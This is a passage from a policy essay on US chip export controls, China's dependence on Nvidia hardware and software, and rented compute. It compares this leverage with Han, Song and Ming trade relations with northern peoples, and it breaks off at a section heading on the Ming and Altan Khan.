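Developers rarely program a chip directly. They use CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has built over nearly two decades, with large libraries of code for common tasks. Huawei released its own equivalent, CANN, in 2018. A developer who moves from one to the other has to adapt programs, test them again and find out why some run slowly.

Software can greatly change how fast a chip runs AI models. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so comparisons based only on hardware specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's.

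The dependence is strongest in training, where tens of thousands of chips may have to work together. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

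A cut-off might weaken this part of the dependence. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix. The Ascend 950 also supports the style of programming that Nvidia built CUDA on, unlike earlier Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks this process could considerably improve Huawei's software, CANN, but that it is still years behind.

### The supply chain and the countries that control it

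A few companies dominate each stage of frontier chip production. Huawei's chips, a buyer's best substitute, also depend on foreign suppliers, so a cut-off can make them scarcer.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with about half the transistor density |
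| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC, both starting to expand |
| Advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Machines still in development |
| Other chip-making tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron and DISCO (Japan) | Naura, Hwatsing and others |

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light, which can draw finer lines, and only ASML sells them. China cannot buy them, so SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that Huawei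 was aiming to mass-produce chips with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027. Epoch AI doubts that China will have such machines by 2030. CSIS adds that Huawei also wants to replace American chip-design software, but must develop most of the replacement from scratch.

For now, memory is the tightest limit. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million of these stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. It estimates that 510,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes that year, a third of the total, will contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and account for about two-fifths of the total computing power. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

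The supplier needs different countries to cooperate depending on which product it wants to cut off. The United States can mostly block finished chips on its own, since Nvidia and AMD are American and American law also covers chips that TSMC makes with American technology. It still needs Taiwan to monitor Taiwanese manufacturers. In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC by buying through another company. The United States needs South Korea's help to cut off memory, and help from the Netherlands and Japan to cut off chip-making machines.

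Incomplete agreement among the United States and its allies leaves gaps in export controls. Huawei plans to stack processor layers in its AI chips from 2030, to get around the limits of SMIC's manufacturing process. According to Epoch AI, controls cover Lam Research's tools for etching the vertical connections but not Tokyo Electron's, and barely cover the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, saw China's share of its sales rise from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Han court had to fight for decades to control the Xiongnu's other sources of income, whereas the United States and its allies already control most of the alternatives to Nvidia. They will keep that control only as long as five governments with different commercial interests maintain roughly the same policy.

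### China's share of the world's compute

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate the capacity of a large site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips. They used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

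The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. But even the highest estimate leaves a large gap, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

The gap in national totals is smaller. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, though the American chips were more powerful on average. CSIS argues that the totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the best American developers. It thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time. Horinger has now passed that number, but the largest American site has grown to the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

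The CSIS figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that together these make up almost half of China's AI compute. He thinks only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China under the licences available since December 2025.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is over five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China registers where a server was made and Taiwan registers where it was sent, so machines that pass through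 Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI machines. These trade statistics are good evidence of a large trade in restricted chips, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is less certain because it is partly based on private data.

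The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a direct measure of a single developer's dependence. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the company told reporters that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until 2027.

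These are forecasts from unnamed people, and chips are only one cause of the delays. American companies have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on the answers of American models (distillation). Moonshot's forecast is still informative because it covers what would happen after the company turned to its substitutes. In that forecast, Moonshot would keep making models, but at perhaps half the pace.

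### What a buyer keeps after a cut-off

A chip keeps working for years after the last delivery. CSIS counted 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips in China's stock for the end of 2025, although the United States had banned their sale there in 2023. Grain, by contrast, had to be replaced once people had eaten it. Silk lasted longer, but a chanyu who had given it to his chiefs needed more for the next round of gifts.

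The numbers in this example are invented. A nomad camp has enough grain for six months when its supplier closes the border. An AI developer has 100 units of compute when its supplier stops selling it chips, and 3% of its chips fail each year. A rival also starts with 100 units, but it can keep buying chips and doubles its compute every year.

| Time since the cut-off | Grain left | Developer's compute | Rival's compute | Developer's compute relative to rival's |
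|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months' supply | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 months | none | 98 | 141 | 70% |
| 1 year | none | 97 | 200 | 49% |
| 2 years | none | 94 | 400 | 24% |

The camp has nothing to eat in month seven. A year after the cut-off the developer can do almost everything it could do before, but it has half as much compute as its rival. If *f* is the share of chips that fail each year and *g* is the rival's yearly growth, the developer's position after *t* years is

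((1 − f) / (1 + g))^t.

Because failures are this rare, nearly all of the decline comes from *g*. Being cut off from durable goods therefore hurts the buyer mainly because others keep growing. A substitute reduces the harm. If the developer added 30 units of Chinese-made compute in the first year, it would end that year with 127 units, or 64% of its rival's total.

How much losing access to new chips would hurt a buyer depends on what it uses the compute for. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions could keep using its old chips with little loss, but a company trying to build the world's best model would fall further behind every month. The first premise of the argument is therefore much stronger for the few Chinese companies that compete at the frontier than for the many that only use AI.

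The durability of chips also makes a threat to stop selling them more effective in a long competition than in a short crisis. A supplier that stopped sales during a crisis of a few weeks would barely reduce what the buyer could do in that time. The threat is stronger against a buyer with plans for the next several years, and weaker against one that already has a large stock. The Han court, by contrast, would have had more leverage from withholding grain during a famine.

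The materials for making chips are more like grain, in that they get used up. Huawei can build each stack of memory into only one processor, so a stockpile of millions of stacks could run out within two years. A ban on memory reduces the number of new Ascend chips once the stockpile is empty, but doesn't affect those already in data centres.

### Rented compute

A company that rents compute keeps none of the chips when the rental ends. It also cannot store computing time in advance, as a herder could store grain, because unused time is lost. If the developer in the example rented 40 of its 100 units, losing access to them could leave it with 60 the next morning. It would keep any models it had already trained and saved, but have less capacity to run them or train new ones.

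Chinese companies rent a significant amount of computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026; roughly, "China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, puts the compute they can use abroad at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. If that figure is right, they rented more computing power abroad than Huawei would add at home that year. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it dates from October, before BIS introduced its remote-access rule.

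Most of the rented chips, however, belong to data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The US government can't switch these chips off, so they too will keep running after a cut-off. The November rule therefore works by threatening the operators' future supplies of American chips. That threat is serious for operators that want to expand, but weaker for those that have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing rentals are open to challenge.

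Early signs suggest that operators and their suppliers took the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. The Business Times reported that the price of renting a B300 fell about 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour. We would expect a fall if Chinese tenants were leaving, but a single month's change could have other causes.

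Control of rented compute also depends on the countries that host it. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes Moonshot looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The rule applies in Europe too, but American officials cannot easily find out who is using a data centre abroad without help from the host government or the operator. Operators may also split their sites to stay below the threshold. BIS tried to prevent this by counting linked data centres together if they share work as a single system.

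### A one-off input or a lasting need

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that because chips are durable, selling them to China would speed up Chinese AI without creating lasting dependence. It compares a chip to a generator and rented compute to an electricity company. A generator's seller can't control what the buyer powers with it, and the buyer can later replace it with another make. Chips are likewise "a one-off input". The article argues that Washington should rent out compute or export finished models and applications if it wants lasting influence.

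Just Security acknowledges that CUDA makes leaving Nvidia costly, but argues that Chinese companies can do it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on Nvidia at first, but Anthropic moved most of its work to Amazon's and Google's chips, and Google DeepMind now trains Gemini on Google's. Chinese companies also have a government pressing them to switch, which neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had.

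Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shown that a good developer can move away from CUDA, but both moved to other advanced American chips that they could get in large numbers. A Chinese company has to move to chips that are slower and in short supply. The two examples are therefore good evidence of how hard it is to change software, but poor evidence of how much a company would lose if it were cut off from all American suppliers.

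The main reply to Just Security's generator comparison is that AI developers keep buying chips. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, Moonshot was already looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, for a model much larger than the one it had just released. CSIS cites estimates that training a single frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. Buyers must also replace chips that fail or become too slow to justify the electricity they use. Each new order gives the supplier another chance to refuse, and Nvidia is the easiest choice for buyers whose programs are written for CUDA.

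As Just Security argues, a supplier loses most of its hold over a chip after delivering it, but the reply is also right that a buyer at the frontier soon needs more. That need makes the buyer depend on whoever can sell it compute. It ties Chinese companies to American suppliers only while Huawei and other Chinese makers cannot meet the demand. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least thirteen times Huawei's output in 2026.

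## Who had power over whom: payment, extortion and counter-leverage

Whether the Han treaties with the Xiongnu support the case for conditional access depends on which side used the goods to control the other. The Han court paid the Xiongnu for much of the time between 198 and 133 BCE, and the border was quiet in some of those years, which could mean that the payments bought good conduct. But Jia Yi, a scholar who advised Emperor Wen, thought the payments humiliating and compared the empire to a person hanging upside down.

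### Reward, extortion and leverage

A reward is something extra that a supplier gives for good conduct, and a buyer who turns it down is no worse off than before. In extortion, the buyer threatens harm unless the supplier hands over the goods, whereas with leverage the supplier makes the threat. A reward can become leverage after some years, once the buyer has made plans that depend on it.

Payment, extortion and counter-leverage can all leave the same record, in which the border is quiet while goods go north and raids begin after the goods stop. A reader of such a chronicle can't tell whether the nomads kept the peace because they feared losing the silk or the court sent the silk because it feared a raid.

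The response to a raid is better evidence of who had power. A supplier with leverage would cut supply until the raiders offered something to get it back, whereas a victim of extortion would pay again, and probably pay more. Another sign of extortion is that the supplier would be better off if the buyer disappeared. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection would be glad if the gang left, whereas a merchant loses business when a good customer moves away.

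### The treaties from 198 to 133 BCE

Accounts of the first heqin treaty differ on whether it allowed trade. *What Edward Luttwak Doesn't Know About Ancient China*, an essay on the history and strategy blog The Scholar's Stage, lists trade at certain border stations among the terms. Barfield, whom the essay quotes, thought the first agreements provided payments but no trade. Neither version includes a penalty for raiding.

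The essay counts about a dozen major Xiongnu invasions between 200 and 133 BCE. These are the main ones that it and Markley describe, with what the Han court did next:

| Year (BCE) | What the Xiongnu did | What the Han court did |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Surrounded Liu Bang near Pingcheng | Agreed the first treaty in 198 |
| 177 | Invaded under a noble and took prisoners and livestock | Renewed the treaty |
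| 166 | Invaded with a reported 140,000 horsemen, then raided every year | Renewed the treaty in 162 and promised yearly goods |
| 158 | Invaded with two forces of 30,000 men | Sent six armies, which arrived too late to fight |
| 144 | Attacked Han horse studs and killed 2,000 soldiers | Kept breeding cavalry horses |
| 142 | Attacked again | Drove the raiders back with cavalry |
| 135 | Asked to renew the treaty | Agreed |

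In 166 BCE, according to the *Shiji*, the chanyu led 140,000 horsemen through the frontier passes. That figure comes from the side that lost and may be too high. The horsemen killed a senior provincial commander, carried off large numbers of people and animals, and burned a palace. The chanyu stayed for a little over a month, and the Han army that followed him out killed none of his men. The raids continued in the following years, and the Xiongnu killed more than 10,000 people in Dai province alone.

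The Han court then sent an envoy with a letter, and the chanyu sent an official to apologise and asked to renew the treaty. In a letter of 162 BCE, which Sima Qian quotes in *A Chinese Historian on the Xiongnu*, Emperor Wen blamed the fighting on "evil and deluded men" and declared it past history. He wrote that because the north was so cold, his officials would send the chanyu a fixed amount of grain, yeast, gold, silk, thread and other goods every year. He asked for no compensation and threatened no penalty for another raid.

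The historian Yü Ying-shih found that the Han lost something to the Xiongnu at almost every treaty renewal, as we would expect from extortion. Nobody has a full list of the amounts, so we can't say how much the Xiongnu gained each time. The Xiongnu side was open about the threat. In the *Shiji*'s account, Zhonghang Yue, a Chinese eunuch who had gone over to the chanyu, told Han envoys to stop arguing about customs and make sure their goods were up to standard. If they were not, he said, Xiongnu riders would trample the crops at harvest time.

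His complaint may have been fair. *The Ethos of the Envoy and his Treatment by the Enemy* (van Ess, 2012) argues that the Han court often acted in bad faith. It sent a girl from a minor branch of the imperial family in place of the empress's daughter, may have detained Xiongnu envoys, and probably delivered goods that fell short of what it had promised. If so, some raids may have been attempts to collect what the court owed, and a raid after a short delivery would not show that full payment failed to prevent raids. Other raids came from chiefs whom the chanyu could not restrain, however much the court paid him.

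### Raids, gifts and border markets

Barfield argued in *The Hsiung-nu Imperial Confederacy* that the Xiongnu state lived on outside wealth, and his later work described how raids helped to obtain it. Raids brought in animals and captives for the men who took part. They also gave the chanyu leverage, because after each invasion he could send envoys to suggest that a new treaty would end the trouble. He then used each broken treaty as the starting point for his next demand.

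The chanyu also demanded border trade. Barfield thought the Han court disliked the markets because they would turn the people of the northern provinces towards the steppe and away from the capital. The chanyu therefore had to extort the right to trade, just as he extorted silk.

Barfield cites the length of the peace as evidence that trade made a difference. Treaties that provided payments without trade lasted only a few years, he wrote, but periods of peace became "substantial" once the court had added border markets. One likely reason is that the gifts went to the chanyu and his chiefs, while the markets gave herders, who did most of the raiding, a chance to exchange sheep for cloth and so their own reason to stay at home.

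The evidence for this is thin, however. The two sides made only a handful of treaties, and other things changed along with trade. By Barfield's account there was no treaty trade in the quiet years after 195 BCE, and Markley attributes the quiet to a war that kept the Xiongnu busy against the Yuezhi, their nomadic rivals to the west. In the late 150s the Han government founded more than thirty horse studs in the north, which let its cavalry respond to raids faster. Better defence and open markets would both have lengthened the peace. Historians also disagree about how peaceful the later years were. Van Ess finds no great problems reported under Emperor Jing (reigned 157–141 BCE), but Markley describes attacks in 144 and 142.

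Markley also thinks the markets were a Chinese idea, meant to lure the Xiongnu closer and absorb them. He notes that raiders usually took livestock and prisoners and almost never grain. This weakens Barfield's claim that the chanyu had to force the markets open. It matters less for the claim about peace, because the Xiongnu could value the markets whoever proposed them, and they seem to have kept using them even after the war began.

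### When a cut-off deters

A little arithmetic shows what the Han court would have needed to stop the raids by withholding goods. Suppose that access to the goods is worth *a* to the buyer each year, and that breaking the peace brings a one-off gain of *g*. The supplier responds by stopping supply for *n* years, starting the year after the breach. The buyer values a benefit next year at only a fraction δ of the same benefit now, and economists call δ the discount factor. The lost access is then worth

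a × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

and the buyer keeps the peace if this is at least *g*.

Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a buyer who would gain 15 from a raid and has a discount factor of 0.9. The buyer would lose 10 × 0.9 = 9 from a one-year cut-off, which is less than 15, so he raids. He would lose 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 from a two-year cut-off, which deters him. A less patient buyer, with a discount factor below 0.6, would lose less than 15 even from a permanent cut-off, so a ruler who expects his rivals to overthrow him soon might raid whatever the supplier threatens.

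The rule is one possible explanation for Barfield's pattern. If border markets raised the value of access from 10 to 17 a year, a one-year cut-off would mean a loss of 15.3, which would be enough.

Renewing the treaty on better terms has the opposite effect. Suppose the supplier carries out the two-year cut-off, then raises the yearly goods from 10 to 12 to secure a new treaty. From the third year onwards the buyer gets an extra 2 a year, which is worth

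2 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 14.6.

The buyer now loses only 17.1 − 14.6 = 2.5 by raiding, and the raid still brings in 15. An increase of just 0.3 a year would be enough to make the raid worthwhile. If the cut-off lasts only one year, the extra 2 a year is worth 16.2, more than the 9 that the buyer loses, so it would profit from breaking the treaty even if its raiders took nothing.

Emperor Wen still had good reasons to renew. Another year of fighting could have killed thousands of people, and sending silk was cheaper than war. But the chanyu could learn from each renewal what the next raid might earn him.

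The rule also assumes that the buyer can raid only once, but the Xiongnu raided every year between 166 and 162 BCE. If raiders can take 15 in each year of a cut-off, losing access worth 10 does not hurt them. For a cut-off to work, the supplier must also defend its border well enough that plunder can't replace the lost trade.

### Huhanye's submission

Emperor Wu turned to war in 133 BCE. The second part of The Scholar's Stage essay cites the historian Chang Chun-shu's count of 20 large Han expeditions into Mongolia by 90 BCE. Han cavalry drove the Xiongnu out of the Ordos, the grassland inside the great bend of the Yellow River, and Han armies persuaded or terrified many of the oasis cities into changing sides.

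The long break in treaty payments is the closest thing in this period to a test of a cut-off. In the years after 110 BCE the chanyu sent envoys to ask for the old terms back, so he still wanted the goods. The Han court demanded his heir as a hostage, and he refused. Talks broke down in 107 BCE, and five years later the Xiongnu launched some of the largest attacks on record. More than two decades without treaty goods and several heavy defeats had not made a chanyu submit.

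That changed after the Xiongnu fell into civil war, which had begun by 58 BCE. One of the rival claimants, Huhanye, was losing to his brother Zhizhi, so he sought help from the Han and sent them a son as a hostage. In 51 BCE he went to the Han court himself, paid homage to Emperor Xuan and accepted the duty to bring tribute. The *Hanshu* records that the emperor gave him 8,000 pieces of silk, among other gifts, and that the court sent 34,000 *hu* of grain to feed his people, nearly seven times as much as the chanyu had demanded in 89 BCE.

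The Han court now had leverage over Huhanye because he had asked for support, the court had set the terms, and he could expect to lose its help if he broke them. Yet the court sent north more grain than the amount it had refused to send a generation earlier, so the size of a payment does not reliably show who was in control.

Luttwak treats this submission as the late success of a Han plan to corrupt the Xiongnu with goods. The Scholar's Stage replies that the Han won by slaughter over eighty years, though it also says the Xiongnu elite split partly because they lost goods from China and Central Asia. The war and the cut-off happened together, so nobody can fully separate their effects. Still, the chanyu's refusal before 107 BCE is good evidence that the cut-off was not enough without the war and the split. Huhanye also needed an ally at least as much as he needed silk, partly because of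 the threat from his brother.

The historian Liao Boyuan (廖伯源, 2008) argues more generally that trade could hardly keep the peace while two powers confronted each other, because they did not trust each other and no higher law bound them. In his view, peace came only when one submitted. The best evidence against this view is a peace that the Song dynasty made with an equal power.

### The Song–Liao treaty of 1005

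In late 1004 a Liao army pushed south to Shanyuan, a town near the Yellow River on the way to the Song capital, Kaifeng. Tsao's *Texts on Song-Liao Political Relations* translates an account of the negotiations from the official Song history. Emperor Zhenzong told his envoy to refuse any demand for land, but said there was a precedent for gifts, since the Han had given jade and silk to the chanyu.

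The treaty followed in January 1005. The Song agreed to pay 100,000 taels of silver, or about four tonnes, and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* shows an ingot of about 50 taels from Inner Mongolia that was probably part of one of these payments. Each year's silver would have made about 2,000 ingots of that size. In his oath, the Liao emperor described the payment as help with military expenses.

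According to *The Fragility of Peace* (Smith, 2023), the Song also gave up trying to recover the Sixteen Prefectures, a belt of land between modern Beijing and Datong that the Khitan had controlled since 937. In return, the Liao dropped its claim to two prefectures further south. Both sides promised not to build new defences along a marked border, and each recognised the other's ruler as an emperor.

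The Song agreed to pay while an enemy army was inside its territory, so the treaty began as extortion. But the Liao gave up a claim to land in return, and both sides made promises that the other could check, such as not building new forts, which are hard to hide. The heqin treaties had placed fewer such limits on the Xiongnu.

In 1042, while the Song was losing a war against the Tanguts of Xi Xia, a state to its north-west, the Liao took the chance to demand the southern land again. The Song kept the land but, like the Han court before it, answered the threat with better terms, raising its yearly payment to 200,000 taels of silver and 300,000 bolts of silk. The peace lasted another eighty years, although by the rule above the higher payment should have invited more threats.

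One reason is that the Song could easily afford it. Schwarz-Schilling (2010) judges in *The Treaty of Shanyuan* that the increase made no difference to Song finances. Smith's figures for 1065 support this, with the army costing about 50 million strings of cash out of a government income of 60 million. Even at two strings per tael or bolt, the enlarged payment would have been one million strings, or 2% of the army's cost.

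Through trade, the Song recovered much of the wealth it paid the Liao. The Scholar's Stage's *Striking It Rich in Ancient Times* cites the historian Shiba Yoshinobu, who found that Song exports to the Liao exceeded imports by an average of 800,000 strings a year. This surplus let the Song recover all the silver it had paid. The Liao in effect received silk and a yearly credit to spend on Song goods. A war would have ended the trade as well as the payments, so the Liao had more to lose.

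The Song also kept about 1.2 million paid soldiers, partly because of the Tanguts. These soldiers often fought badly, but there were enough of them that the Liao could not count on an easy victory. The treaty is therefore good evidence that payment and trade can keep a long peace between two states that are both able to fight, but it does not show that payment would have protected a defenceless Song.

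The Song, which supplied the payments, ended the peace despite Liao restraint because it decided it had more to gain from war. According to Schwarz-Schilling, 112 years after the treaty the Song opened secret talks with the Jurchen, hoping to regain the Sixteen Prefectures. It then renounced the treaty and attacked the Liao in 1122, with disastrous results. The Jurchen destroyed the Liao in 1125, then turned on the Song and took Kaifeng.

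The Jurchen also gained far more from conquest than the Liao had gained from the treaty. Shiba reports that they seized a Song silver reserve worth 40 million taels, equal to 200 years of silver payments at the rate set in 1042. The figure may be inflated, but even a twentieth of it would equal ten years' payments. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of yearly payments is worth only nine years' payments today, so yearly gifts cannot deter an enemy that is confident of taking the treasury.

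### The Tanguts and the threat of 1066

The Song had more leverage over the Tanguts than over the Liao. In the peace of 1044 it agreed to give them about 250,000 units of silk, silver and tea a year and to open two border markets. In return, the Tangut ruler accepted a rank below the Song emperor's. Smith describes how Song officials in the following decades closed border markets to punish Tangut offences.

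In 1066 the Tangut ruler Liangzuo led a large army against the Song frontier at Dashuncheng, where crossbowmen and Tibetan auxiliaries held him off. The chief councillor, Han Qi, wanted to stop the yearly payments at once and demand an explanation. Another senior minister, Wen Yanbo, feared this would worsen the conflict. The emperor sided with Han Qi and sent an envoy. Liangzuo, worried about losing his payments, blamed the attack on a frontier official and said he had already had the man executed.

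This is one of the clearest cases of a nomads' neighbour making a ruler back down by threatening to cut off supplies, although the Tanguts farmed as well as herded. The success was modest, because the attack had already failed, leaving Liangzuo little plunder to weigh against the payments, and he gave up almost nothing by making his excuse. We also can't tell how long the threat would have restrained him, because the next year a Song general seized the Tangut town of Suizhou with the new emperor's encouragement, and the Song moved towards a war of its own choosing.

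### Horses

Apart from raids, the northern peoples' main counter-leverage was that Chinese courts needed their horses. An army without cavalry could not catch raiders, and farmers had taken much of China's best grazing land for crops. Markley writes that by 99 BCE, years of campaigning had left the Han so short of horses that General Li Ling marched into the steppe with infantry and wagons. His men ran out of crossbow bolts, and the Xiongnu captured him.

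Emperor Wu had also tried to buy horses with gifts. According to Van Ess, he sent six to ten missions a year to Ferghana, in Central Asia, to get more of its prized horses. Eventually the Central Asian states had so many Han goods that they no longer valued them. In the rule's terms, the value of further access had fallen close to zero. The emperor then sent armies to take the horses.

The Song relied even more on foreign horses. According to Shiba, the Tanguts sold it 20,000 a year, each worth about 20 bolts of silk. Together they were worth about 400,000 bolts, twice the silk in the first yearly payment to the Liao. If the Song closed the markets to punish a raid, it risked losing horses that it needed to stop the next one. Such counter-leverage makes a cut-off more harmful to the supplier and weakens the defences the supplier needs to carry it out.

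Chinese governments looked for other sources of horses. The Song bought from Jiaosiluo, a Tibetan ruler who became its main supplier of war horses and grew immensely rich. But after his family split into rival factions, unrest along the border began to cut off that trade too. The Han took the more direct approach of breeding their own horses, and the Xiongnu attacked their stud farms in 144 BCE. The Xiongnu may simply have wanted the horses, but the raid also damaged the Han court's best chance of doing without Xiongnu horses.

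### Rare earths in the bargaining over chips

China's nearest modern equivalent to the horse is critical minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missile guidance systems. It also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and several other minerals to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls.

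On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, presents this as a response to the chip controls. But it came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, which were at least as direct a cause. The bargaining that followed covered tariffs, minerals and chips together:

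| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales | Resumes some rare earth exports |
| September to October 2025 | Extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Extends its controls to more minerals and to foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October controls for a year |
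| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures but extends its suspensions |

ARPU's *The Lutnick Insult*, a newsletter that draws on the Financial Times, describes the July agreement as an exchange of H20 sales for rare earths. The November exchange is better documented. China's October controls would have covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that China suspended these controls partly in exchange for the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) cites a White House statement that China also agreed to end investigations of American chip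 companies. China kept the April licensing system, as the trade publication Skillings points out, so it gave up only part of its counter-leverage.

In one respect this resembles the heqin pattern, since the buyer harmed the seller and then got better terms. Minerals were probably not the only reason for the better terms, since Nvidia wanted the sales and the US government took a share of the proceeds. A refusal to sell also differs morally and practically from a raid. The Xiongnu killed people and took property, and the Han would have been safer with no neighbour at all, whereas the United States would not be better off if China's mines disappeared. China was using the same kind of threat with minerals that the United States was using with chips, and each had become a supplier to the other.

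But China's threat may work faster, because a factory uses up its stock of magnets and then has to stop, whereas chips last for years. In a dispute of a few months, this gives China an advantage despite the long-run importance of chips. Triolo expects the mineral controls to constrain American action against China for a decade, because replacing even part of the supply chain will take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He advises companies on China and wants narrower chip controls, so he has reasons to stress the harm done by the present ones. But the United States does need new mines and refineries, and it can't build them in the middle of a dispute.

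The events of November 2026 suggest that counter-leverage has limits. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls for two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States went ahead with its remote-access rule anyway. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised to retaliate if Washington enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A week later China extended its pause on the gallium ban too.

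China may have decided that retaliation would harm it more than the rule did, or it may be saving the threat for later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further. The pause on the October rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027 and the pause on gallium and related minerals on 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The American grace period for data centres that already serve Chinese customers runs until 17 February. China will therefore have to decide whether to renew both pauses before it can see how strictly the United States enforces the rule against those centres.

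## Did open trade bring peace? The Ming and the Mongols

From 1541 the Mongol ruler Altan Khan repeatedly asked the Ming dynasty for trade. The court refused for ten years, opened a market in 1551, closed it the next year and let trade resume only in 1571. Trade policy changed while the ruler and the stretch of border stayed the same, so these decades are the best available test of whether open trade kept the peace. The frontier official Fang Fengshi (or Feng Feng-shih) told the court in 1577 that "when there are markets and tribute, there is no war". But he had helped negotiate the 1571 agreement, so he was also defending his own work.

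### Requests, refusals and a short-lived market

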